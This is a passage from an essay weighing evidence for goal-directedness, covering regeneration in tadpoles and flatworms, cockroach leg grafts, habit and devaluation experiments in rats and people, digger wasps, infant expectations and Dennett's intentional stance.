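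The unusual paths rule out the simplest open-loop explanation, in which each facial organ always moves a fixed distance *d* in a fixed direction. An organ that started at *x* + *e* instead of *x* would then finish at *x* + *e* + *d*, with its original error *e* intact. Since the errors shrank, the movement must have depended on where the organ was. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin proposed that facial structures measure their positions relative to neighbouring organs. That is a closed loop, but it might be purely local, with no representation of a whole face.

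Later experiments showed which defects tadpoles can repair. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues exposed embryos to one of three chemicals for a limited period and compared the animals' head cartilage at an early and a late tadpole stage.

| Treatment | Severe cartilage defects, early stage | Severe cartilage defects, late stage |
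|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | 90–98% | 90–98% |

A fourth treatment blocked cartilage formation by interfering with a gene. About 80 per cent of those tadpoles had visibly malformed cartilage at first, and 43 per cent did later. In the tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551, some of the cartilage was missing. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make a missing piece.

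Staining cartilage kills the animal, so these percentages compare different tadpoles. If the most deformed ones died early, the proportion of severe defects would fall without any repair. However, the researchers also followed the eyes of individual living tadpoles. Most of the tadpoles with eyes misshapen by thioridazine matched untreated animals by the end. In one tadpole with two malformed eyes, one eye improved greatly and the other did not, which suggests that repair can happen separately on each side of the head.

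Repair can also fail for reasons other than missing cartilage. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*. Early on, both drugs had distorted the angle of one cartilage in the floor of the mouth to a similar degree. The thioridazine group later corrected the angle, but it got worse in the ivermectin group. The spread of the lower-jaw cartilage also worsened in every ivermectin-treated tadpole. Their eyes were normally shaped at the early stage but abnormally shaped later.

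The size of the initial error therefore does not determine whether a tadpole can correct it. Jones and colleagues found slightly higher activity in two genes for enzymes that break down the material between cells, and in a gene that helps regulate those enzymes, but only in the tadpoles that were repairing themselves. The nerves of the two groups also differed. Someone who explains repair by local rules can say that the rules need those enzymes. Someone who explains it by a goal can say that the ivermectin tadpoles still had a normal face as their target but lacked the tools to reach it, or that the drug changed the target. Unless researchers can measure the target separately, the goal explanation fits success and failure equally well. All three studies came from Tufts University, where Levin works, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

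### Kidney tubules with fewer cells

In 1945 the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser described salamander larvae with unusual numbers of chromosome sets. An ordinary larva has two sets, and cells with more sets are larger. The larvae were still roughly the usual size because they had fewer cells. Their kidney tubules also kept about the same width. According to Levin, eight to ten ordinary cells form a tubule's wall in cross-section, but when the cells are very large, a single cell bends round to enclose the channel.

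Larger cells alone do not explain this. A cell with five chromosome sets instead of two has about 2.5 times the usual volume. If it kept its proportions, it would be about 1.36 times as wide (the cube root of 2.5), so it would still take six or seven cells to go round the tubule. To form the wall with fewer, the cells must also change shape.

Levin regards this as a striking case of the same end reached by different means. In his view, the usual tubule depends on communication between cells, the single-cell version on the bending of a cell's internal skeleton, and the large-scale goal determines which mechanism operates. But Levin infers this switch of mechanism from the shapes of the cells, because Fankhauser's microscope slides did not show the molecular processes behind them.

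A rule with no reference to cells could also keep the width constant. In a tube under internal pressure *p*, with tension *T* in its wall, the forces balance when the radius is

*r* = *T*/*p*.

The number of cells doesn't appear in this equation, so if cell size affected neither the tension nor the pressure, the tube would have the same width whether its wall contained ten cells or one. Nobody has shown that newt tubules work this way. A researcher could test whether the tissue controls width itself by changing the pressure or tension while the tubule forms and seeing whether it still reaches its usual width.

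The compensation also has limits. Amphibian embryos with only one set of chromosomes have smaller and more numerous cells, but they usually swell and die young. Harmful genes that a second set would normally mask probably contribute to this, so cell size may not be the cause.

### Two-headed flatworms

The most direct evidence for a stored target comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle normally grows a head at its front and a tail at its back. In 2010 Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues cut out such pieces and soaked them for about two days in octanol. This chemical blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical current and small molecules. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the middle pieces again grew two heads,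 although nobody had altered their genes.

Gap junctions carry small molecules as well as current, so this experiment does not show that the disturbance was purely electrical. In 2019 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues produced two-headed worms by using drugs to change the voltage across cell membranes during the first three hours after cutting, which supports an electrical cause.

A lasting change without a change in genes does not prove that an organism has a new goal. Levin himself describes single-celled animals that had a small patch of their surface surgically rotated. Their descendants inherit the rotated patch, and the tiny hairs on it push food away from the mouth. Biologists usually explain this inheritance by local copying, in which new rows of hairs take their direction from the old rows beside them. Something similar might happen in a two-headed planarian. If someone cuts off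 both heads, each cut end is next to tissue that recently supported a head, and that tissue may make a head more likely to grow back.

In 2017, Durant, Levin and colleagues reported that after octanol treatment, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads, and most of the rest grew into apparently normal worms with one head. When the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. A voltage-sensitive dye showed an abnormal electrical pattern in the worms before the second cut, and a drug that restored the voltage also restored normal regrowth. Local copying from a visible second head cannot explain this result, because the normal-looking worms never had a second head.

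Levin compares the electrical pattern to a memory of a two-headed body, stored in a one-headed worm. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he claims more generally that someone who knows how to read and rewrite a system's set point doesn't need to know how the system will reach it. The planarian experiments fit that claim well, since a simple treatment leads to a complete second head, with a brain and eyes.

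The details fit less well with a rewritten set point. If the target were now two heads, nearly every piece should grow two, but about three quarters do not. A constant chance of one in four looks more like a switch that the treatment has left unstable, so that it can tip either way at each cut. The timing is also odd, because a one-headed worm with a two-headed target is already in error but does nothing until someone cuts it. A heater, by contrast, comes on as soon as someone turns up the thermostat. Levin could reply that injury switches the comparison on. That is possible, but he would need evidence that the worm compares its anatomy with the pattern, and that the pattern does not just influence which way a wound develops.

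The protein beta-catenin is a good candidate for such a switch. In 2008 two research groups reduced it in planarians and found that heads grew where tails should have been. The level of beta-catenin activity at a wound helps determine whether a head or a tail forms, and voltage may act partly by influencing that outcome.

Levin's group has also used gap junction blockers to make worms of a triangular-headed species regrow the rounder or flatter heads of other species. Within about a month, the worms returned to their usual head shape. This is better evidence of a target than the second heads are, because the worms corrected a finished head without another cut. However, it supports the original target, not a new one set by the experimenters.

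### A repair that makes the leg worse

The clearest way to distinguish a goal for the whole from local rules is to find a case where they lead to different results. Experiments on cockroach legs by Horst Bohn and others around 1970 provide one.

Suppose the cells along one segment of the leg have position values from 1 at the base to 9 at the tip. The local rule is that if cells with non-adjacent values meet, they divide until the missing values lie between them. If a surgeon removes the middle of the segment and joins 1–2 to 7–9, new cells fill in 3, 4, 5 and 6. The segment regains its normal length, as it would if it had a normal leg as its goal.

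Now suppose the surgeon joins a long stump, 1–7, to a long graft, 3–9. The segment is already too long. A system that aimed at a normal leg should remove tissue or at least add none. But 7 and 3 are not adjacent, so the local rule adds 6, 5 and 4:

1 2 3 4 5 6 7 **6 5 4** 3 4 5 6 7 8 9

The segment now has 17 positions instead of 9, and the new middle part runs backwards. In cockroaches, the leg does grow even longer, and the bristles on the new section point the wrong way. In 1976 Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant extended the idea to other animals. Their model also explained why a salamander can grow extra limbs when a surgeon grafts the regrowing tip of a left leg onto a right stump. The same rule explains why growth stops once a normal leg is complete, since all neighbouring cells then match.

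A defender of goals could instead say that each cell has the smaller goal of having matching neighbours. This reasonably describes a closed loop, and it resembles the comparison each cell makes in bubble sort. But it gives up the claim that the cockroach's tissue is working towards a leg. On this evidence, leg-shaped results are a by-product of local matching, at least in insects, since local matching would produce both the successful repair and the deformed one.

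This conclusion should not be extended to every tissue. Levin cites an old experiment in which tails grafted onto the sides of amphibians slowly turned into limbs. The cells at the tip of the tail were still surrounded by other tail cells, so matching between immediate neighbours would not obviously make them change. Some influence from the rest of the body must have reached them, but the result does not show whether it was a gradient spreading along the graft or a signal that compares the structure with its place in the body.

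### What the two accounts disagree about

Levin often contrasts his view with emergence, which he describes as "entirely feed-forward, or open loop". The tadpoles and salamanders rule out an open-loop account, but he accepts in the same article that biologists already recognise feedback everywhere. The French flag gradient and the cockroach's matching rule both correct disturbances without a stored picture of the result. His serious opponents hold that local rules with feedback are sufficient, and that the word "goal" adds nothing.

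A simulation by Levin's own group makes the difference clearer. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) evolved a sheet of simulated cells that could form a French flag. A small neural network controlled each cell's exchange of chemicals with its neighbours, and all the cells received more energy as the pattern came closer to the flag. The evolved sheets recovered after disturbances, although selection had never rewarded recovery.

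However, each neural network had 11 inputs, and one was the percentage difference in size between the cell's patch and a correct stripe. In a sheet of 300 cells, each stripe should contain 100, so a cell in a patch of 80 would receive an error of 20 per cent. The programmers supplied both the target size and the measurement. Pio-Lopez and colleagues therefore showed that evolution can use a large-scale error signal, but not that such a signal arises among cells that start with only local information. Their sheet and Wolpert's gradient can produce the same flag, but only the sheet contains anything like the inner representation of an endpoint that Okasha looked for.

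For many experiments, the goal-based and local-rule accounts describe the same mechanism in different words. If a French flag loses one half, "the gradient restores the proportions" and "the tissue corrects its pattern" can both be true. The accounts make different predictions when a whole-body target would require something that the local rule does not.

| Situation | Local rules with feedback | A stored target for the whole |
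|---|---|---|
| A graft makes a leg too long, and its cells do not match | The leg grows longer still | The leg shortens, or at least stops growing |
| A treatment changes the pattern in an intact animal | Nothing need happen until a wound or mismatch occurs | The animal begins to remodel itself |
| An experimenter tries to write a new body plan | Only the few forms that the rules already allow are possible | Many forms are possible, including unfamiliar ones |
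| The altered animal meets new obstacles | It may end in some other form | It still reaches the new form by other routes |

Cockroach legs support the local rules in the first situation. The one-headed planarians support them in the second, although the heads that returned to their normal shape show that some intact animals remodel themselves. The third and fourth situations would make the best tests. Researchers could try to write a body plan that no planarian normally has, such as a head of a chosen intermediate size. They could also cut altered worms lengthwise, or swap their parts, and check whether the pieces still end up with two heads. Nobody has established that a rewritten body plan survives a wide range of such obstacles, as a new goal would have to under James's test.

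### Is the talk of goals needed?

Several critics think that experiments like these do not justify the vocabulary of goals. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that all organisms, with or without nervous systems, are capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. They call this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The science writer Philip Ball agrees that it would need strong proof, but in *A response to 'Biological agency'* he objects that their criticism is too broad.

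Levin is not a clear example of their target, because he says that goals need only the right causal structure and do not conflict with physics. The criticism that explanations may not need goals applies to him more directly. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientific account of agency should show both where agency fits among causes and that explanations cannot do without it.

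One of Levin's examples comes close to meeting the second condition. To regrow its tail, a tadpole needs a particular proton pump, a protein that moves charged particles across the cell membrane. A yeast pump with no structural resemblance to it can take its place because it produces the right voltage. An explanation that mentioned only the original protein would not show why the replacement works. This is a good reason to include voltage in the explanation, but not yet a goal, since voltage is an ordinary physical quantity and could be part of a local rule.

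Organicists object from the opposite direction, holding that living things differ fundamentally from machines because they produce and maintain themselves. On this view, an organism's needs are its own, whereas a thermostat's set point serves whoever installed it. The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post called *Why TAME is lame*. Footnotes2Plato's *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology* (2024) describes the post as caustic and argues that organicists accept mechanisms but regard them as parts of larger living processes. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) trace the long dispute between mechanists and organicists to the apparent mismatch between molecular machinery and the purposeful creatures it builds.

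Natural selection offers another way to justify talk of purpose. Brandon (2006) explains in *Teleology in self-organizing systems* that, since Darwin, biologists have been able to say a wing is for flying because selection favoured wings for that effect. But order can also arise from the dynamics of a complex system without selection, and Brandon asks how far the language of purpose applies to it. One of Levin's most unusual cases raises the same question. Planarians in water containing barium, which blocks the potassium channels in their cells, lose their heads and then grow new ones that tolerate it, changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Levin thinks planarians have probably never encountered barium in nature. If so, selection cannot have favoured this response for dealing with barium. Levin suggests that selection may instead have favoured a general ability to cope with overexcited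 cells, and that ability would then have a purpose in Brandon's sense. But if the recovery is a by-product of how the worm's gene networks behave, selection gives no reason to call it purposeful.

Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, has changed the terms of the dispute. He argues for "strong forms of teleology" in biology, but holds that such claims are about scientists' models and not the system itself. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon is right to treat a patient as a machine, and a psychotherapist is right not to. He would judge the idea of a goal by whether it leads researchers to discoveries they would not otherwise have made. By that standard, the planarian work supports the idea, because the search for a stored pattern led his group to the normal-looking worms that can grow a second head.

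This standard makes Levin's position easier to defend but weakens what he can conclude from his experiments. A set point that someone can find with a dye and change with a drug is part of the worm, whatever model a scientist prefers. A model can suggest useful experiments and still be wrong about what the worm contains. If Levin means only that the model is useful, a critic can accept every planarian result and still explain it by switches and gradients. If he means that the worm stores a target and works to reach it, the critic can ask him to show where the worm measures the difference between that target and its present body.

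## Blocked paths and devalued rewards in animals and infants

A hungry rat's goal is easier to investigate than a flatworm's target, which nobody has measured separately from its body. An experimenter can choose the rat's reward and control how the rat gets it. Psychologists use this control to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of the consequences. They can block the route to an outcome, make the outcome worthless, or cut the link between the action and the outcome.

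### Three ways to interfere with a goal

Suppose a rat presses a lever for food. Let *P*(*O*|*A*) be the probability that it gets the food if it presses, and *P*(*O*|not *A*) the probability that it gets the food anyway. The difference,

Δ*P* = *P*(*O*|*A*) − *P*(*O*|not *A*),

measures how much pressing helps. If the food is worth *V* to the rat, a goal-directed rat should press only when *V* × Δ*P* is greater than the effort of pressing. With *V* = 10 and Δ*P* = 0.6, for example, pressing is worth any effort below 6.

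Blocking the route reduces Δ*P* to zero for one action but leaves another that still works. Outcome devaluation makes the outcome worthless, which reduces *V* but leaves the action as effective as before. Contingency degradation cuts the link between action and outcome, which reduces Δ*P*, sometimes below zero, although the rat still wants the food. A habit depends on neither *V* nor Δ*P*, so it should continue in all three cases until new experience weakens it.

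| Intervention | Goal-directed animal | Animal acting from habit | What the intervention can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the route | Takes another route | Repeats the blocked one | Whether the animal has other means to the same end |
| Make the outcome worthless | Stops | Continues | Whether the outcome's present value controls the action |
| Cut the link between action and outcome | Stops, but still wants the outcome | Continues | Whether the action depends on what it produces |

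A rat that takes a detour may just have a second habit for that obstacle. Devaluation can reveal this, because a rat with two habits would keep using both after it stopped wanting the food. But a rat that passes the devaluation test might still be unable to find another way to get the food if the lever jammed. It might also press only because the lever reminds it of food. Such a rat would press less once the food disgusted it, even if it had never learned that pressing produces food. An experimenter can detect this by delivering food only when the rat does not press.

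Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite evidence that the contingency degradation and devaluation tests measure different things. Some injuries to a rat's hippocampal structures make it insensitive to a broken link between action and outcome but leave it sensitive to devaluation.

### Rats that go round a block

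The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, thought that people call an animal's behaviour intelligent when it finds a way round a blocked direct route, but not when it simply takes an obvious direct one. In his tests, the goal, the obstacle and the way round all had to be in plain view, and the animal had to need only movements it already made, so a failure was hard to blame on missing information or physical inability.

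In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik applied a similar idea to rats. Their maze had three paths to food, of which path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 joined before they reached the food. The rats learned to prefer path 1, then path 2, then path 3. When a block closed path 1 before the junction, they took path 2. Tolman and Honzik then put the block in the section that paths 1 and 2 shared. A rat that met it on path 1 and turned back could try path 2, its usual second choice, or go straight to path 3, the only one still open. Most rats on a raised maze without walls chose path 3.

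A rat guided only by a ranking of three habits should have tried path 2. Tolman argued in 1933 that conditioning could not explain the result, because the rats seemed to know that one block closed two paths. Zing-Yang Kuo was less convinced in his 1937 paper *Forced Movement or Insight?*, and in 1991 Ciancia identified methodological biases that weaken Tolman's interpretation.

The best-documented failures to replicate concern a different maze. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish taught rats to reach food by a series of turns, then blocked the corridor and opened 18 others that fanned out. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that led most directly to the food, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. However, a lamp near the food could have guided them. In a later version without visual cues, rats tended to choose paths on the right, towards the food. This tendency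 disappeared when the experimenters balanced the left and right turns in training and made the last turn a left.

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the 1946 procedure with people. According to FORRT's *Studies in spatial learning. I. Orientation and the short-cut*, an entry in a database of replications, people with no distinctive cues near the goal did not choose the most direct corridor. elduvelle (2026), a co-author of a meta-analysis of these experiments, writes that the most solid replications got completely different results from the original, and that those with somewhat similar results had too few subjects or poor designs. A shortcut to food is therefore weak evidence that a rat has a map, unless the experimenter has ruled out lamps and turning habits as explanations.

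The philosopher Charles Taylor used detour problems in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) to argue against stimulus-response theory, which holds that training strengthens a connection between a stimulus and a response. He objected that the usual maze experiment, which trains and tests the animal on the same path, is only one of many possible kinds. On a single path, "the rat learned these movements" and "the rat learned to get to the food" predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour in detour problems, where Taylor thought training helps an animal to "see" the solution more readily. He concluded that an action such as getting to the food is not equivalent to any fixed set of movements, so a theory that connects stimuli to movements leaves out what the animal has learned.

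A stimulus-response theorist can reply that a detour is a new sequence of old habits, each triggered by what the animal sees at that point. As with James's frogs, detours alone cannot easily rule out this explanation, because experimenters rarely know everything an animal has practised.

### When the reward loses its value

Devaluation tests the theory more directly. If a reward only strengthens the connection between the sight of a lever and pressing it, the rat learns nothing about what pressing produces. If the reward later becomes disgusting, the rat should keep pressing as often as before until pressing has brought it the disgusting food.

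The British psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this prediction in the early 1980s. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, explains the method:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. With no lever available, some of the rats eat the food and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. They develop an aversion to the food.
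3. The lever returns but produces nothing. Since no food arrives, the rats cannot learn during this test that pressing now leads to something nasty.
4. The lever produces food again, so that the experimenter can check that the aversion worked.

After 100 rewards, rats with the aversion pressed less in step 3 than rats without it. They had learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad, and they combined the two. Stimulus-response theory did not allow for rats learning what pressing produces.

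In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500. Every press earned one reward. The rats with less training again pressed less after devaluation. The rats with more training pressed about as often as rats that still liked the food. They pressed less when the food returned in step 4, so they had acquired the aversion too.

Before the devaluation, an observer would have seen both groups of rats press a lever and eat. The pressing was goal-directed in the group that had received 100 rewards and habitual in the group that had received 500. A system's default behaviour can therefore stay the same while what controls it changes.

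Adams and Dickinson went on to investigate what causes the change. Repetition alone does not explain it:

| Training | Less pressing after devaluation? |
|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one for every press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one for every press | No |
| About 500 presses for 100 rewards, over 2 days | Yes |
| About 500 presses for 100 rewards, over 10 days | No |
| 100 earned rewards, plus several hundred free ones | No |
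| Rewards that depend on the number of presses | Yes |
| Rewards that depend on the time since the last one | No |

The last two rows come from a 1983 experiment that kept the number of rewards equal. If rewards depend on the number of presses, a rat that presses faster earns more. If they depend mainly on time, extra presses make little difference, so the rat has less reason to connect its pressing with the food.

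Long training makes a habit more likely but does not guarantee one. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on several responses with different rewards, and even heavily practised responses remained sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson's group suggested that rats who switch between responses keep noticing which action produces which reward. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a schedule based on the number of presses. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less if they had just had some alcohol.

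Cutting the link between pressing and reward gave a result similar to Adams's. In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets, until each lever had produced 120 rewards for some rats and 360 for others. They then also gave the rats free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less. The rats with more training kept pressing both levers as before, although they lost sugar by doing so.

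Overtrained rats seem to keep their knowledge of what pressing produces. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated such rats' infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats' pressing became sensitive to the food's value again. Nelson takes this to mean that the habit had suppressed the knowledge. On the view that a goal is an inner state, the overtrained rats therefore still had what they needed to pursue the food as a goal, but it did not control their pressing. Tugby could say that the habit masks a power the rats still have.

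Nelson also changed the size or schedule of the reward after pressing was well established. The rats then appeared sensitive to the food's value despite their long training. Nelson suggests that habits develop when the overall relation between behaviour and reward becomes predictable. If so, an unexpected change can put an action back under the control of its goal, as well as reveal which kind of control is at work. This is the best evidence in the rat experiments that interference helps to make behaviour goal-directed, although the rat must already have learned what its action produces.

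### Overtraining in people

Habits seem common in everyday human life. Nelson mentions someone who, on the way to fetch a car, stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce such habits in a laboratory.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one until they had had enough. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five later experiments that failed to find such an effect. In one close replication, people pressed an average of 2,105 times in one day or 11,407 times over three days, and both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. Another experiment used foot pedals that prevented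 unpleasant shocks to the wrists. After 2 or 33 practice trials with each signal, the researchers disconnected one wrist from the shocks. The extra practice did not make people more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

Two other groups also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but noticed that many people kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training. They proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that people who are full may still want to earn snacks for later, or may press because they have nothing else to do.

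They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. In 107 students, three days of training again had no more effect than one, and far fewer people seemed to act from habit than in the earlier studies. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the earlier data, too, people kept pressing more when devaluation had been less effective. A devaluation test therefore has the same weakness as Powers's test for controlled variables, because it depends on the experimenter's guess about the goal. For example, a person who is collecting snacks for later may still value them when full.

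Molinero and colleagues instead cut the link between action and reward. During training, a key press in any given second had a 60 per cent chance of earning a reward, and waiting earned nothing, so Δ*P* was 0.6. In the test, pressing still had a 60 per cent chance, but waiting had a 90 per cent chance, so Δ*P* fell to −0.3. Fifty students had practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. In the test, they slowed from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second on the more practised response and from 0.88 to 0.36 on the other. The researchers found no effect of overtraining in this experiment or in two further ones.

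People may form habits in these experiments and override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite studies in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but adapted to the new situation when they had more time. A practised person with time to think can therefore behave like a rat with little training, so the failures do not show that people form no habits. An experimenter who wants to expose a habit may have to hurry people as well as train them.

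### A wasp and a goose

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of an animal whose behaviour seems mechanical once it is disturbed. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside and comes out to pull it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp and reported it in 1879. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Daniel Dennett retold the story for thirty years.

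Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to its origins and found that it leaves out half the evidence. Fabre tested another colony of the same species, and those wasps caught on after a few attempts. Later observers also got mixed results:

| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the prey moved |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One American *Sphex*, on three days | Inspected again 4, 4 and 7 times, then pulled the prey straight in |
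| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the routine changed |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 9 did not finish |

Fabre believed that instincts were fixed, and he treated the quicker wasps as exceptions. The engineer Dean Wooldridge brought the story to cognitive science in 1963. Keijzer found that Wooldridge's likely source gave the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result.

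The repetition is also less foolish than it looks. Some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they cannot skip it without learning a new movement. Parasites may threaten the nest, and Brockmann thought the routine helps keep prey from getting stuck. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar slid away six times without an experimenter moving it. On the seventh attempt, the wasp seized it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

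Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp persisted in getting her cricket to the burrow, fetching it every time he moved it. Moving the prey showed only that, for a while, she did not skip one particular step of her routine. Baerends found flexibility at a larger scale in *Ammophila*, which visits several nests and brings more caterpillars as its larvae grow. He used artificial nests to change what a wasp found on her morning inspection, and she adjusted her deliveries for the rest of the day. The wasp's provisioning is a feedback loop that contains a fairly rigid sequence of steps.

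In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose combines a fixed movement with one that adjusts to the egg when she retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it towards her, moving her bill from side to side to stop it slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she still draws her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop.

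When a goose rolls an egg back to her nest, the whole movement looks like one continuous effort to retrieve it. Removing the egg separates an open-loop pull, which runs to the end even without the egg, from closed-loop corrections that depend on it. Calling the pull itself goal-directed would misdescribe how it works from moment to moment. But the pull is only part of how a goose retrieves eggs, and the fact that it continues without an egg does not show that the rest is equally rigid.

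### What infants expect after a detour

Humans start interpreting detours in infancy. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. The infants watched it repeatedly until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed the small circle either making the same jump or moving straight to the large one.

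The infants looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, even though the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Infants usually look longer at things they do not expect, so infants who had learned only a pattern of movement should have looked longer at the straight path. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, showed no such difference in looking time. Both groups had seen the same movement, so their responses must have differed because of whether the barrier gave the circle a reason to jump.

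Gergely and colleagues concluded that 12-month-olds identify an agent's goal and judge whether its actions are a rational way to reach it. The infants seemed to expect the circle to keep the same goal but change how it got there, as James expected of Romeo. They also seemed to expect it to take the shortest available route, which James's test does not require. A longer route therefore looks like a means to an end only if the observer can see what blocks a shorter one.

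Infants could explain the circle's action by its goal without thinking that the circle wants anything. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates this with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the action by its goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind. The article proposes that infants begin with the first kind of explanation, which nine-month-olds already seem to use, and that the second kind develops from it.

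Infants can attribute a goal without seeing an obstacle. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand repeatedly grasping one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Even some six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy. The swap resembles a blocked-route test because the old movement no longer leads to the original toy.

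The looking times in both experiments are evidence about observers, who readily see a goal when movement is efficient and fits its surroundings. They don't show that the thing on display has a goal. The circles were animated shapes, and a programmer had chosen both routes in advance. Keijzer suspects that the wasp story is so memorable because people have a similar automatic tendency to tell agents from other things, and the wasp seems to change from an agent into something else. People may therefore be too impressed by both a neat detour and a failure to make one.

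### Reaching for a toy in the wrong place

Infants' own actions can be directed at a goal and still be wrong. In a test devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Many infants between about eight and twelve months old reach for A again, which is called the A-not-B error.

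The infant still seems interested in the toy, but it appears to fail James's test, because its reach has not changed with the situation. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that the infant's behaviour is goal-directed despite the error. They require that the infant start an action in relation to a goal, adapt the action to disturbances or try another way, and finish appropriately. It can finish by recognising success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up in a coherent way. On their account, infants who make the A-not-B error meet all three requirements, and the mistake comes from poor coordination between their goals and their practised ways of acting.

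The error also resembles an overtrained rat's lever pressing, since both the infant and the rat repeat an action that used to bring a reward and don't adjust it to a change. The interventions used on rats could test whether the infant reaches to get the toy or from habit. After the infant has found the toy at A several times, an experimenter could let it play with the toy until it is bored, then hide the toy at A again. The infant should lose interest in reaching if it was reaching to get the toy, but carry on if it was reaching from habit. A lid on A that needs a new movement to open would test whether the infant is repeating a movement or trying to get at what is inside. If it opened the lid, found nothing and then turned to B, that would be strong evidence that it had been looking for the toy all along.

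## The intentional stance and the choice between a goal and a fixed rule

Infants predict behaviour by assuming a goal when they expect an animated circle to take the short way round, and so do psychologists when they say that a rat presses a lever to get food. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and in *True Believers* (1981) he argued that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs and desires. The argument bears on James's test because the stance saves the most effort when a system can reach the same end in many different ways.

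### Three ways to predict a system

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting that a pot left too long on the stove will burn. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if the clock is filled with liquid helium, they need the physical stance to predict whether it will ring.

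An observer takes the intentional stance by treating a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook a few moves later.

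The intentional stance has to supply predictions that the observer could not otherwise have made, or could have made only with much more work. Without this requirement, it could be applied to everything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as the real one does. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit.

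### What a Martian physicist would miss

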